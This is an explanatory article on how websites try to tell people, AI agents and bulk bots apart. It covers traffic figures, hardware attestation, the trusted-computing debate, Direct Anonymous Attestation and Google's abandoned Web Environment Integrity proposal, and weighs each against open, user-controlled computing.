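# Verifying AI agents online and keeping computing open: attestation, signed requests and anonymous credentials

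## Why websites want to verify agents, and what open computing means

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks for someone, and many of those tasks involve visiting websites. Sites often want to know whether a visitor is a person, a program working for one person, or one of many copies of a program run in bulk. Engineers have proposed several ways to find out, including hardware checks on the visitor's device, digital signatures on requests, and tokens that show a visitor passed some check without identifying the visitor. Each of these methods gives some party a say over which devices, programs or operators may use the web.

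Suppose a fan asks an agent to buy two tickets for a concert. When sales open, the agent submits the order, and in the same minute a scalper's program places five hundred orders of the same size, each through a different household's internet connection. For every order, the seller sees a network address, a self-reported browser name and perhaps a login. No single request shows that one party placed five hundred of the orders and means to resell the tickets. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, uses the same example in *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) and sees no meaningful difference between an assistant that books concert tickets and a person who books them by hand.

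How much the seller can learn depends partly on where the agent runs. A cloud agent runs on the servers of the company that offers it, and that company can sign the agent's requests. According to Cloudflare, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud division already do this for traffic from their platforms. A local agent runs on its user's own computer or phone, often inside the user's existing browser. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for heads of public services and businesses, points out that a site may then receive the same cookies, account details and device signals that it would receive from the user. Detection software can sometimes infer from behaviour that a program is clicking, but it cannot reliably establish that the customer told the program to click. The difference most disadvantages independent agents, those from outside the large platform, browser and AI companies,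 because a hobbyist's program on a laptop has no well-known operator to sign its requests.

### What websites are defending against

Much of the harm comes from volume. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, lists comment spam, floods of requests that knock a site offline, and credential stuffing, in which an attacker tries stolen passwords on many accounts. None of these would be feasible by hand. Cloudflare also lists fake accounts, data extraction, and advertising fraud. A site funded by advertising needs some confidence that people see the ads, and an agent that fetches an article's text without displaying the page removes that confidence even if it makes only one request.

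Well-behaved agents also cost money to serve. In TechSpot's *Cloudflare says humans could become a "rounding error"* (2026), Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, compares a shopper who checks five retailers for a camera with an agent that might check 5,000 sites. Cloudflare sells protection against bots, so it has an interest in forecasting heavy agent traffic, but the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, has measured the load on its own servers. *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia* (Petrillo and Müller, 2025), a set of slides, attributes 35% of the Foundation's page views and 65% of its most expensive traffic to bots. Human readers tend to request pages that are already stored on a nearby server. Crawlers, the programs that work through a site page by page, also request obscure pages, and those requests go on to the main data centres. The Foundation's bandwidth use had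 risen by 50% since January 2024, largely because of bots.

In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation said that agents operated by OpenAI had sent it millions of automated requests. The traffic may have contributed to a May outage of the query service for Wikidata, its database of facts. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026) reports that half of outside queries timed out during the outage. The Foundation had already begun to tie access to identification. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026) reproduces a March notice announcing low request limits for programs that do not identify themselves and higher limits for those that do. At the time, unidentified programs made about 33% of requests to the Foundation's programming interfaces.

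Blocking all automation would be simpler, but it would turn away customers. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, quotes Rudy Yang, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, who expects no business owner will want to be unable to serve this new kind of customer. Many sites still block all automation for now. Mozilla observes that sites which would accept a person's agent block it along with abusive bots because they can't effectively tell the two apart.

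### How much traffic is automated

Published estimates of bots' share of web traffic range from about a third to well over half, mainly because they count different things. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) cites about 35% for Wikimedia and over 50% for Cloudflare. It is an April 2026 draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The Wikimedia figure is the share of page views reported in the 2025 slides. Cloudflare's figure has since risen, and Osmonbekov puts it at 57.5% of webpage requests in June 2026.

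TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which uses Cloudflare's data, puts bots at 35.49% of all requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.13% a year earlier, which leaves people in a clear majority. Cloudflare's *2025 Year in Review* compares humans and bots only on requests for HTML, the file that holds a page's text and structure. This difference probably explains why the two sources seem to disagree. A person's browser also fetches images, scripts and fonts, while many bots request only the HTML, so people account for a larger share of all requests than of HTML requests.

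Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) gives an even higher figure for bots, over 53% of web traffic in 2025, up from 51% the year before. TechnologyChecker notes that Imperva, a security firm, measures traffic to the applications it defends, where bots concentrate.

Cloudflare's figures are also estimates. Cloudflare's *Bot classes* counts a request with a score from 1 to 29 as automated and one with a score from 30 to 99 as human, so a change in the scoring can look like a change in bot traffic. On 24 September 2026 the worldwide bot share of requests jumped by about two percentage points. The share also changed abruptly that day in the United States, Germany and Singapore, and TechnologyChecker suspects a reclassification. A share of requests is also different from a share of visitors. In *The web's top user?*, the IBM researcher Sandi Besen says that one question to a research agent can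 set off about 20 searches.

Agents that do tasks such as buying tickets make up very little of these totals. The 13% in *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) comes from the data firm 51Degrees and covers AI bots of every sort. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) summarises 2025 figures from HUMAN Security, another seller of bot defences. Agents that carry out tasks in a browser produced 1.7% of the AI-driven traffic in that data, and nearly all the rest came from crawlers that gather training data and scrapers that collect pages for immediate use. Agent traffic grew from a tiny base by 7,851% in a year, according to the HUMAN Security report that Osmonbekov cites. Sites today mostly face bulk collection, and the rules they adopt against it will also apply to the agents that people send on errands.

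### Why the older tests are failing

For years, sites relied on puzzles and fingerprints. The puzzles, called CAPTCHAs, ask visitors to do things that were once hard for software, such as reading distorted letters or picking out photographs. Mozilla says that generative AI has made CAPTCHAs ineffective and that bots now solve them faster and more reliably than people. CAPTCHAs are still common. In September 2026, TechnologyChecker found Google's version, reCAPTCHA, on about 3.6 million of the 29.9 million business domains it crawls.

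Fingerprinting combines small details that a browser reveals, such as its network address and the way it sets up encryption, to single out one visitor. Sites can draw only rough inferences from these details. In an example from Cloudflare, a site that allows each visitor ten requests a second might allow a hundred from a busy address that it guesses belongs to a VPN, a service that routes many people's traffic through shared addresses. Advertisers can use the same details to follow people around the web, so privacy-minded browsers now hide or blur them. People who use these protections look more like bots, and Mozilla reports that they run into registration walls, block pages and repeated CAPTCHAs.

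Detectors sometimes block legitimate traffic and sometimes miss bots. Osmonbekov mentions a University of Bamberg study in which detection systems produced partial blocks of real traffic at rates of 7% to 15%. Heise's *Wikipedia* reports that visits to Wikipedia appeared to climb in May and June 2025. After an update to the site's detection systems, staff attributed much of the rise to bots built to pass as people.

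Some sites have responded by asking for an email address or a login on the first visit, and others by monitoring visitors more closely. The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots* describes Cloudflare Precursor, a 2026 product that follows a visitor's behaviour through a whole session instead of checking once at the start. Both responses take more information from everyone, including the people the site wants to admit.

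### Five claims behind the word "identity"

In the newer schemes, the visitor provides positive evidence. Many depend on attestation, a signed statement by a trusted party about a device, a piece of software or its operator. People discussing such evidence often use "identity" for at least five different claims.

| Claim | What can prove it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The device is genuine | Device attestation, which Apple's Private Access Tokens also rely on | Whether a person or a program is using the device |
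| The software is unmodified | Device attestation that also measures the software; Google's abandoned Web Environment Integrity would have brought this to browsers | What the user is doing with the approved software |
| A named company operates the agent | Signed requests (Web Bot Auth) | For whom the company is acting |
| A particular user authorised it | None of the schemes in this table; a login shows control of an account, and a signed permission from the user could show more | Whether the user's purpose is acceptable to the site |
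| The requests stay within a limit | Privacy Pass tokens, if the issuer rations them; anonymous credentials with a built-in limit | Who is asking, and why |

The scalper can satisfy most of the list. Five hundred ordinary phones are all genuine devices with unmodified software, although they cost money, which is why a device check is useful against bulk abuse. If the scalper hires a well-known company's cloud agent, the requests carry a valid signature. The scalper has also authorised every purchase. A cap of four tickets per buyer addresses the harm directly, provided that the scalper cannot cheaply pose as five hundred buyers. The site therefore has to tie the cap to a scarce resource, meaning something an attacker cannot cheaply acquire in bulk, such as a phone, a paid subscription or an established account.

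Mozilla concludes that assurance of a rate limit would be enough for sites worried about bulk abuse, without a visitor's identity or proof of approved software. The argument is persuasive for tickets and spam, but it doesn't cover cases where a single wrongful request does the damage. If software cancels a customer's contract, the company needs to know whether the customer asked for that, and Loosemore stresses that today's bot defences cannot establish this. A valid login is evidence that someone controls the account, but it doesn't show who or what made the request. Loosemore advises checking an agent's evidence where it offers any, and always safeguarding the action itself with a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the person, a receipt and a way to undo the result.

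### What makes computing open

Computing is open and user-controlled when any software that follows the public protocols can connect, and owners can change what runs on their own devices. The web meets this standard to the extent that a new client (the program on the visitor's side) can connect without permission, owners can change their software, and people can visit sites without anyone tracking them.

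The web has done well on the first two. *The endpoint of Web Environment Integrity is a closed Web*, an essay on the internet technology blog Educated Guesswork, gives the example of Google's Chrome browser, which worked with existing web servers from the day it launched because both sides followed published standards. Users can also add screen readers, translation or ad blockers even if a site's owner objects. The web has done worse on tracking, as the history of fingerprinting shows.

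A verification scheme can protect openness or privacy without protecting both. A login wall admits any browser but ties each visit to an account. Apple's Private Access Tokens prevent a site from linking one visit to the next, but according to Mozilla they require a device over which the manufacturer keeps overall control. Cloudflare proposes judging schemes by whether anyone, anywhere, can build a device or browser, use any operating system, and still reach the web. The company writes that "we should stop" if attestation from particular manufacturers becomes the only workable signal. It also concedes that no widely deployed system yet keeps a visitor both anonymous and accountable.

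The American telephone network went through a version of this dispute. For most of the twentieth century, AT&T's Bell System held a near-monopoly on telephone service, and customers rented their phones from its subsidiary Western Electric. As Educated Guesswork recounts, a telephone was a simple device that worked over two copper wires, and other firms could easily have built one. But a rule backed by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) barred customers from attaching any equipment the telephone company had not supplied. In its 1968 Carterfone decision, the FCC struck down the rule and let people connect their own equipment as long as it did not harm the network. Cordless phones, answering machines and fax machines followed, as did the modems that many households first used to reach the internet.

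AT&T had some reason for its fears. Its engineers had designed the network assuming that every part of it could be trusted, and hobbyists known as phreaks exploited that assumption to make free long-distance calls. But the 1968 condition concerned what a device did to the network and let customers choose the device. A cap on requests follows the same principle, whereas a rule that admits only approved hardware is closer to the one the FCC abolished. The comparison is limited because a single regulator could open the whole telephone network, while each website decides for itself whom to serve. Carterfone also offers no guidance on tracking, because the telephone company already knew which subscriber to bill for every line.

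## How a device proves which software it is running

A browser describes itself to each website it visits, and the site ordinarily cannot check the description. In the early 2000s, some online banks claimed to require Microsoft's Internet Explorer. Customers who preferred another browser set it to identify itself as Internet Explorer, and the banks let them in. Seth Schoen gives this example in *Trusted Computing* (2003), a paper for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group.

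Remote attestation replaces the browser's description of itself with a report that a chip in the device signs. The owner can decline to send the report but cannot alter it.

### The check, step by step

*Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024) sets out the procedure for routers, switches and firewalls. The procedure relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that many PCs also contain. Many newer devices apply the same principle but use a protected part of the main system instead.

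At the factory, the chip generates a pair of keys, a private one that signs data and a public one that anyone can use to check the signature. The private key never leaves the chip. The manufacturer signs a certificate stating that the public key belongs to a genuine chip. The verifier, meaning whoever checks the report, can then recognise any chip from that manufacturer without having seen it before. A website can act as its own verifier or rely on a separate one.

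Each time the device starts, every program measures the next one before launching it. To measure a program is to compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the program changes. The firmware, which runs first, measures the loader, and the loader measures the operating system. Each fingerprint goes into a register inside the chip, and the chip permits only one kind of update:

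new value = H(old value, H(program))

Here H is the hash function. No command can set the register to a chosen value, and only a restart clears it. This addresses what Fedorkow and colleagues call the "Lying Endpoint" problem, in which malicious software takes over a machine and also controls what the machine reports. The program that runs before the malicious one records the malicious program's fingerprint before it starts, and the malicious program cannot remove that record. The weak point is the code that makes the first measurement, because nothing measures that code and the verifier has to assume it is sound.

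To request a report, the verifier sends a fresh random number. The chip signs the register's value together with that number, so an earlier reply can't be reused. The device also sends a log of every program it measured. The log isn't signed, but the verifier can check it by recomputing the register's value from it and comparing the result with the signed value.

Last, the verifier compares the fingerprints with a list of accepted values, which usually comes from the software's maker. The comparison can show that the software is known to be good, known to be bad, or unknown. Whoever runs the verifier decides what to do in each case.

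### One pass and one failure

In a simplified example, suppose that fingerprints have two digits, the register starts at 0, and each update multiplies the old value by 7, adds the new fingerprint and keeps the last two digits. A laptop's firmware has the fingerprint 12, and its loader has 45. Its original operating system has the fingerprint 83, and the one its owner later installs has 31.

| Program measured | Laptop as sold | After the owner's change |
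|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 7 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| Loader | 7 × 12 + 45 = 129, keep 29 | 29 |
| Operating system | 7 × 29 + 83 = 286, keep 86 | 7 × 29 + 31 = 234, keep 34 |

The owner connects to her bank using the laptop as it was sold. The bank sends the random number 5071, and the chip signs "86, 5071". The certificate is genuine, the random number matches the one the bank sent, and 86 is on the bank's list, so the laptop passes.

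She then installs the other operating system, perhaps because the original no longer receives security updates. This time the bank sends 6618 and the chip signs "34, 6618". The signature is still valid, but 34 is not on the list, so the bank denies her access.

She could try to get around this in several ways, but none of them works on a real chip. If she edits the log to show the original system, the bank's calculation gives 86, which doesn't match the signed value of 34. If she resends her old reply, it contains 5071 instead of the bank's new number, 6618. She could sign "86, 6618" with a key she made herself, but no manufacturer has certified that key. In the toy arithmetic, she could bring the register back to 86 by measuring one more program with the fingerprint 48. But real hash values are 256 bits long in the current version of the chip, and nobody knows a practical way to construct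 a program that would produce the value she needs.

She might also forward the bank's challenge to an unmodified laptop and return that laptop's answer. Fedorkow and colleagues prevent this by putting the device's serial number in the certificates for both the connection and the report. They limit their design to equipment whose identity doesn't need to be private. On a personal laptop, the same defence would give every website a number it could use to recognise the owner.

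The failed report does not show whether the new system is a virus or an improvement because, as Schoen points out, a hash can only be used to tell programs apart, not to evaluate them. The owner's only legitimate remedy is to persuade the bank to accept 34, and she would have to ask again after every change because each new version has a new fingerprint.

### Why the owner cannot control the report

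The bank can rely on 86 as evidence of the owner's software only because she can't get the chip to sign 86 while running the other system. The bank can therefore detect changes she makes deliberately as easily as it detects an intruder's. She still has the right to install what she likes, but the bank can refuse her service because of it.

Attestation does no harm when the device's owner and the verifier want the same thing. A company that checks its own routers is both owner and verifier, and Fedorkow and colleagues allow it to install its own keys if it would rather not rely on the manufacturer's. EFF, which opposes attestation on the web, accepts that a human rights worker might send attestation reports to a trusted technologist to find out whether a government has planted spyware.

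In other uses, the verifier's interests conflict with the owner's. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a general design for such systems by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, includes a manufacturer that wants to keep a machine-learning model secret on devices it has sold, and counts the customer among the possible attackers. The chip does the same work for this manufacturer as for the human rights worker, so more accurate measurement cannot settle the dispute over who may decide what the chip signs.

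### The trusted-computing debate

These arguments developed in the early 2000s, when Microsoft, Intel, IBM, HP and AMD were promoting a more secure PC under the name "trusted computing". Their consortium, the Trusted Computing Group, specified the chip. IBM had sold it in ThinkPad laptops since May 2002, and Microsoft was planning Windows software that would use it, initially called Palladium.

Schoen was a critic, but he took the security case seriously. PCs of the time commonly kept the keys to private documents on the same disk as the documents, and the SirCam worm had emailed people's files to strangers. The new hardware could isolate programs from one another in memory and "seal" a file so that only the program that created it, on the same machine, could open it. With attestation, other computers could stop sending private information to an infected machine until someone repaired it.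 Schoen worried about what other computers might refuse to do. Opponents commonly thought that the new PCs themselves would refuse to run unapproved software, but he pointed out that nothing in the design required that.

The security researcher Ross Anderson (2003), in *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, argues that the design moves ultimate control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote the software running on it, and asks "security for whom?" He worried mainly about lock-in. In his example, a law firm that wanted to leave Microsoft Office in 2003 had to install a rival product, retrain its staff and convert its files. Once a thousand clients had sent it protected documents, it would also need signed permission from each of them, so it would stay with Office and Microsoft could raise its prices.

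Anderson saw a problem for free software, which anyone may modify. A company could pay a laboratory to evaluate one version of Linux and get it certified. Users could still legally change the code, but the changed version would have no certificate and would not work with the protected services. Independent agents face the same problem wherever a site accepts only certified software, because their makers often cannot pay for an evaluation and their users may alter them.

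Richard Stallman, who founded the free-software movement, preferred the name "treacherous computing". He argues in *Can You Trust Your Computer?* that people under the power of a large company need to be able to disguise what their computers are doing, and that attestation takes this ability away. He also dismissed the security case because Microsoft had promised that existing programs would keep running, so in his view viruses could go on doing whatever they already did. Schoen's account is more convincing on this point. The hardware would not stop every infection, but it could keep a flaw in a web browser from exposing a word processor's files.

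Supporters replied that the system was voluntary, since an owner could switch the chip off or decline to send a report. Anderson answered that an owner who did so would lose the keys to her own protected files and perhaps access to her bank account. Schoen (2003) likewise warned Intel, in *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8*, that owners could lose control under its version of the technology even if they had to opt in. According to EFF (2004), even the consortium's own design principles mentioned a shift in the balance of power within the PC and new threats to competition.

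The critics expected all this to happen sooner than it did. Anderson thought the drawbacks of switching the chip off might be intolerable by 2008. In a 2015 postscript, Stallman called the PC chip a "total failure" as a platform for copy protection and judged it harmless for the time being. By 2022 he had changed his mind because a newer version of the chip supported attestation. Another reason was that Google's checks on Android were already keeping some banking apps off GrapheneOS, a modified version of Android. Schoen had described a website that turns away any visitor without an approved browser, and Google's abandoned Web Environment Integrity proposal of 2023 would have made such a site practical.

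### Schoen's owner override

Schoen wanted to keep the hardware but change one rule, so that an owner who is physically present at the machine and proves she owns it can have the chip sign a report of her choice. He called this idea Owner Override, and Boing Boing's *Making trusted computing safe for Democracy* (2002) carried an early version of it. In the earlier example, the owner could sit down at the laptop and have it sign 86 while the register holds 34. A virus could not do this, because it cannot be physically present. The report would then show only whether the software had changed without the owner's knowledge.

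| Use of attestation | As designed | With the override |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a virus the owner does not know about | Works | Works |
| Enforcing an employer's rules on computers it owns | Works | Works |
| Shutting out rival browsers or programs | Works | Fails |
| Enforcing copy protection against the buyer | Works | Fails |
| Preventing cheating in online games | Works | Fails |
| Trusting calculations that strangers' computers perform | Works | Fails |

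Schoen conceded the losses in the last two rows, and also that rules protecting people from their own mistakes would remain hard to enforce. A bank might have good reason to want such rules, for instance when a fraudster talks a customer into installing a fake app. He still thought the trade worthwhile, since a PC without attestation could not do any of these things anyway. CITP Blog's *Fixing Trusted Computing*, a comment from Princeton's technology-policy centre, agreed that the override would remove most of the harm and keep most of the security.

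For a website trying to keep out abusive bots, the override is a bigger problem than this assessment suggests. The ticket scalper owns his phones, so he could use the override by hand on each one to make it report approved software, just as the bank customer could. Websites are in the same position as the game companies, because the person they want to check owns the device.

The manufacturers did not take up the idea. Schoen reports in *Give TCPA an Owner Override* that EFF was in regular contact with the manufacturers and that they had so far resisted the override. A comment at Stanford CIS (2003), the law school's Center for Internet and Society, compared the override with a regulation that would forbid companies to misuse the measurements. It reached no firm conclusion, partly because a company can easily present an anti-competitive rule as a security measure.

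A related proposal would let a device's owner decide which software may start. Boing Boing's *The coming civil war over general purpose computing* (2012) contrasts a chip that comes with a fixed set of trusted signers, and blocks software signed by anyone else, with a chip whose owner chooses the signers. The second kind would assure the owner that nobody had tampered with her machine. The operator of a distant website, such as her bank, would have little reason to accept her choice of signers, so the proposal does not help her prove to the bank which software she is running.

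### Anonymous reports

Cryptographers made more progress on privacy. If a chip signs every report with the same unique, certified key, websites can use that key to track the chip's owner. *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained* (Camenisch, 2007) reviews attempts to solve this problem. Manufacturers could make chips indistinguishable by putting the same key in all of them, but once someone extracted and published that key, anyone could imitate a genuine chip.

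The consortium's first solution placed a trusted organisation, the Privacy CA, between the chip and the website. The chip made a new key, identified itself to the Privacy CA with its permanent key, and received a certificate for the new one. The website saw only the new key. But the Privacy CA had to be available for every transaction, and if it shared its records with the website, the two together could identify the chip.

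Brickell, Camenisch and Chen designed Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA), which removes the go-between from each transaction. The consortium adopted it for version 1.2 of the chip. An issuer certifies a secret number f inside the chip in advance. The chip later gives the website a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that the chip holds a valid certificate without revealing the certificate or f. Nobody, including the issuer, can trace the proof to a particular chip. This protection depends on trustworthy software in the rest of the device, because a corrupted program could attach an identifying number to every message.

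Anonymity creates a difficulty of its own, since a verifier still needs to recognise a chip whose secret has leaked. Each proof therefore comes with a tag:

N = ζ^f

The base ζ (zeta) is a number that the two sides agree on, and the arithmetic makes it infeasible to work back from the tag N to the secret f. If the chip picks a new random base each time, no two tags match, so its visits can't be linked. If the base comes from the website's name, the chip shows the same tag on every visit to that site and a different tag at other sites. In arithmetic modulo 23, for example, a chip with the secret 7 would show 13 at a site whose base is 2, since 2^7 leaves the remainder 13. At a site whose base is 3, it would show 2. The numbers used in practice are so large that the two sites could not tell that the tags came from one chip.

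To catch a leaked secret, a verifier can compute the tag that each published secret would produce and reject any match, or it can treat a tag as suspect if it appears too often. Researchers have recently recovered attestation keys from hardware, and a thief who kept such a key private and used it sparingly would escape both tests.

DAA hides which chip produced a report but doesn't change the software value in it. The laptop with the other operating system still sends 34, and the bank still refuses it, though the bank no longer knows which laptop it has refused. Stallman's and Anderson's complaints still apply, since neither depended on the bank knowing the customer's name.

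The tags do allow a less intrusive check. A ticket seller that only wants to cap orders per device could count tags and ignore the software value. Buyers could then run any operating system, and Schoen's override would not affect the count, because it changes the reported software but not the chip's secret. The seller would still exclude anyone whose device has no certified chip.

### A genuine device with an unknown operator

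If a device passes the check, a certified chip signed the report and the measured programs matched the list when they started. Passing is weaker evidence of what has happened since. Fedorkow and colleagues' design does not cover continuous checking of running software, so an attacker who exploits a flaw after startup may not change the result.

The report also doesn't show who is operating the device. If an AI agent uses the ordinary browser on an approved phone to buy two tickets, the phone passes because its firmware, operating system and browser are unchanged. The result is the same if the owner makes the purchase or if the agent is working for a scalper.

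Educated Guesswork points out that one approved device, such as a phone, can produce attestations for browsers on many other machines, as fast as its hardware allows. Without a limit on attestations per device, a basic pass shows only that someone could afford one approved device.

Birkholz and colleagues similarly distinguish a genuine device from an authorised one. A business that checks the laptops on its network wants to admit only the ones it owns, not every healthy laptop of the same make. To do that, it needs something specific to the device or its user, such as a registered key.

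The designers of trusted computing planned a separate feature from attestation to detect a person. Schoen describes a protected path from the keyboard to a program, which would let the program distinguish typing by someone physically present from input generated by other software. A ticket seller that relied on this feature would block both the scalper's program and the fan's agent, because nobody is at the keyboard in either case.

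## Web Environment Integrity, Google's abandoned proposal for browsers

In April 2023, four Google engineers published Web Environment Integrity (WEI), a plan to let any website request an attestation from a visitor's browser. Rival browser makers and several of Chrome's own engineers argued about it in public for months before Google dropped it that November, when it was still a prototype. Many of the objections also apply to the device checks now in use.

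### From the page's request to the server's check

In *Web Environment Integrity Explainer*, Wiser, Benko and colleagues (2023) describe a procedure with three participants: the web page, the site's server, and an attester that vouches for the device. They expected the attester to come with the operating system in most cases, and gave Google Play on Android as an example.

Suppose the ticket seller had adopted WEI. When the fan presses "buy", the seller's server creates a content binding, which is text that identifies this request, for instance by its address and the session number 678. The page passes the text to the browser. The browser adds the site's domain name, hashes the combined text, and sends the hash to the attester. The attester signs a short token containing the hash and its verdict on the device. The page sends this token, about 500 bytes long, to the seller's server with the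 order.

The server checks that it trusts this attester, that the signature fits the attester's public key, that the token is recent, and that the hash matches the order it received. The hash check prevents a scalper from copying the token from session 678 and attaching it to session 679. This binding does the same job as the bank's random number in the laptop example, and it also ties the token to one site and one action. The server must do all the checking, since a visitor can rewrite any script that runs in her own browser. It could also ask the attester for further signals, such as whether the device had been making an implausible number of requests.

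The seller would decide what to do with the result. Google planned to start with Android, according to *Intent to Prototype* (Wiser, 2023), which announced the work to the developers of Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is built. Lauren Liberda, a critic in the discussion, noted that the Android prototype got its verdict from Play Integrity, a check that Google already offered to apps.

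### What the token would contain

The engineers settled only part of the token's contents and asked for comments on the rest.

| Status | Contents |
|---|---|
| Included at a minimum | The attester's name; its verdict on whether the device is trustworthy |
| Undecided | How finely to grade the verdict; the name of the browser or other app that asked; an indicator for limiting requests per device |
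| Ruled out | A unique device ID that websites could read |

Wiser and colleagues wanted every field to have only a few possible values. A trust score, for example, might be low, medium or high, because a score with a million possible values might single out one visitor. Browsers would also keep each site's tokens separate, so that two sites could not compare them and recognise the same person. Browsers would not tell the attester which sites a person visited.

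Some of this still needed research. The proposal had no finished method for making attesters keep their answers coarse. Google also wanted engineers to be able to inspect a limited number of attestations when the system made mistakes, and it passed over the more private design behind Apple's Private Access Tokens because that design gave websites no way to report such mistakes. Google had not yet worked out how to allow this debugging without letting attesters and websites track people on a large scale.

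### The case for the proposal

The Web Environment Integrity proposal gave four examples of people who depend on a site's trust in its visitors. Readers like free sites, and the advertisers who fund those sites will pay only for views by humans. Members of a social network want to know whether real people made a post popular. Players of a browser game want opponents whose software obeys the rules. Bank customers sometimes install malware that imitates the bank's app, and the bank could protect them if it could tell which software was sending a request. Wiser added a fifth example, fans who lose concert tickets to fake buyers.

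WEI would have given sites one small signed statement in place of the many revealing details that fingerprinting collects. Browser makers were removing the features that both trackers and fraud detectors relied on, so Wiser thought it somewhat urgent to give the fraud detectors an alternative.

The privacy argument holds only if sites stop fingerprinting once they have the token, and nothing in the design required them to. Martin Thomson of Mozilla doubted that they would. According to *Fighting Fraud without Fingerprinting*, the minutes of a September 2023 session at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a web standards body, he thought extra signals would simply improve fingerprints.

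Supporters also argued that companies wanting attestations might offer their services only as phone apps, which can already obtain them. Rick Byers, one of the engineers who approve new Chromium features, thought the web on Android might need some device signal to carry the same content as apps. Tom Jones, who worked on digital wallets, likewise expected services that need to trust the client to move outside the browser. EFF called this approach a race to the bottom because it would make the web as restrictive as apps to stop companies from preferring apps.

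EFF found some truth in all the claims that the proposal would help against fraud and cheating, but compared it to a shop handcuffing every customer. EFF accepted that the shop would lose less to thieves and might even lower its prices. It objected to burdening every customer with the shop's problem.

### Why checking the device is not enough

Eric Rescorla, who writes Educated Guesswork, doubts that the minimum token would have served most of these purposes. In the examples about advertising, social media and games, the attacker controls the browser. A favourable verdict would show only that the attacker owns one approved device, which can be used to get verdicts for many browsers.

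Limiting the number of attestations per device would help, since the scalper would have to buy more phones. The limit would be hard to set, because some people browse enough to exceed it. It also wouldn't stop cheating in the game, because a cheat makes an ordinary number of requests from a genuine device and has altered only the software. The attestation would have to cover the software too. The game's operator would presumably keep a list of trusted browsers and reject all others, including any that people had built themselves, or at least make them less convenient to use.

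Even if a site knew which browser a visitor was using, it could not be sure how that browser would behave. Firefox has hundreds of settings, some of which probably let users change its behaviour in ways a site would not want, and most browsers accept extensions that allow further changes. Wiser and colleagues promised that people could keep their extensions and that a modified browser could still request a token. Rescorla could not see how to reconcile this with the purpose of the check. If the game accepted tokens from modified browsers, a player could cheat by installing an extension, but if it refused them, honest players would have to give up their extensions.

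Chris Palmer, who had recently left the Chrome team, expected publishers to start rejecting browsers that support extensions. Chrome's mobile versions did not support extensions, and phones were the most common type of device, so a publisher might reject those browsers without losing most of its audience. In the discussion under Wiser's announcement, Palmer asked his former colleagues to retract the proposal.

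Rescorla's reasoning is convincing for games and other uses that depend on how a browser behaves. It is less convincing for bulk abuse, where a limit per device could raise the attacker's costs without inspecting the browser. Rescorla allows for such a system and compares it to Apple's Private Access Tokens, which he considers bad but less bad than WEI.

None of this would have told a site whether a person was present, although the proposal's first example was about proving that visitors are human. Byers pointed out that he could still plug a monitor, keyboard and mouse into a fully attested device and have an AI bot control them while imitating a human. An AI agent that drives the ordinary browser on an approved phone could pass without the extra hardware. But if the fan's agent used a browser compiled by a hobbyist, on an operating system that no accepted attester covered, it would have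 no token to present when buying the two tickets.

### Ad blocking, the suspected purpose

Many critics believed that WEI would end up being used against ad blockers. Sites lose revenue when visitors block ads, and many already try to detect blockers and refuse service to the people who use them. Google itself sells advertising, and *NEW*, a post from the maker of the Vivaldi browser, pointed out that the proposal's first example concerned ads.

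The published design gives the suspicion only indirect support. It did not list detecting ad blockers as a use, and it listed interference with extensions among its non-goals. The minimum token could not have revealed an ad blocker, because it described the device and not the browser's contents. EFF later described WEI as if the signed statement would have covered plug-ins and settings, which the engineers had not proposed.

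The better argument is that websites would later have asked for more. An attestation has to cover the whole browser to detect ad blocking, and Rescorla expected a "huge financial incentive" to extend it that far once the basic machinery existed. The intent behind the proposal would then have mattered little, because websites would have decided what to demand and attesters what to supply.

EFF argues that ad blockers let users answer a site's terms with a counter-offer. It says pop-up ads died out when enough people installed software that blocked them. The same ability to alter a page lets people with photosensitive epilepsy or poor contrast vision reformat sites to read them safely.

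### The reaction in 2023

Mozilla opposed the proposal in a statement that It's FOSS's *Google's New Web Environment Integrity Proposal Dismissed by Brave, Mozilla, and Vivaldi* attributes to Brian Grinstead. It objected, among other things, that tools for blind users, automated tests, web archives and search engines need to receive content intended for humans and then transform or index it. A scheme for detecting "non-human traffic" would probably obstruct them. Crawlers for search and archiving are the clearest case, because they run on servers, without a consumer device that could be attested. A screen reader on an approved laptop might well have passed, at least under the minimum design, but the worry about assistive tools was still reasonable. When someone raised it at the W3C session, Philipp Pfeiffenberger, who co-wrote the proposal, called the subject critical and regretted that assistive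 technology is also the first route people use to automate a browser.

Brave builds its browser from Chromium's code, so it would have had to remove WEI itself. In *Web Environment Integrity*, Snyder said that Brave would do this and that the proposal moved power from users to large websites, including Google's own.

Vivaldi, which also competes with Chrome, doubted that refusing to adopt the feature would be enough. A browser without it would have no tokens, so any site that required them would turn its users away. Google could make its own sites depend on the feature, or require it of sites that carry Google's ads. Vivaldi also asked who the attesters would be. Google would decide for Android, and presumably Microsoft for Windows and Apple for the Mac, which left Linux users without an obvious attester. Vivaldi was guessing about what Google would do with its sites and ads, but the proposal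 itself gave Google Play as an example of an attester.

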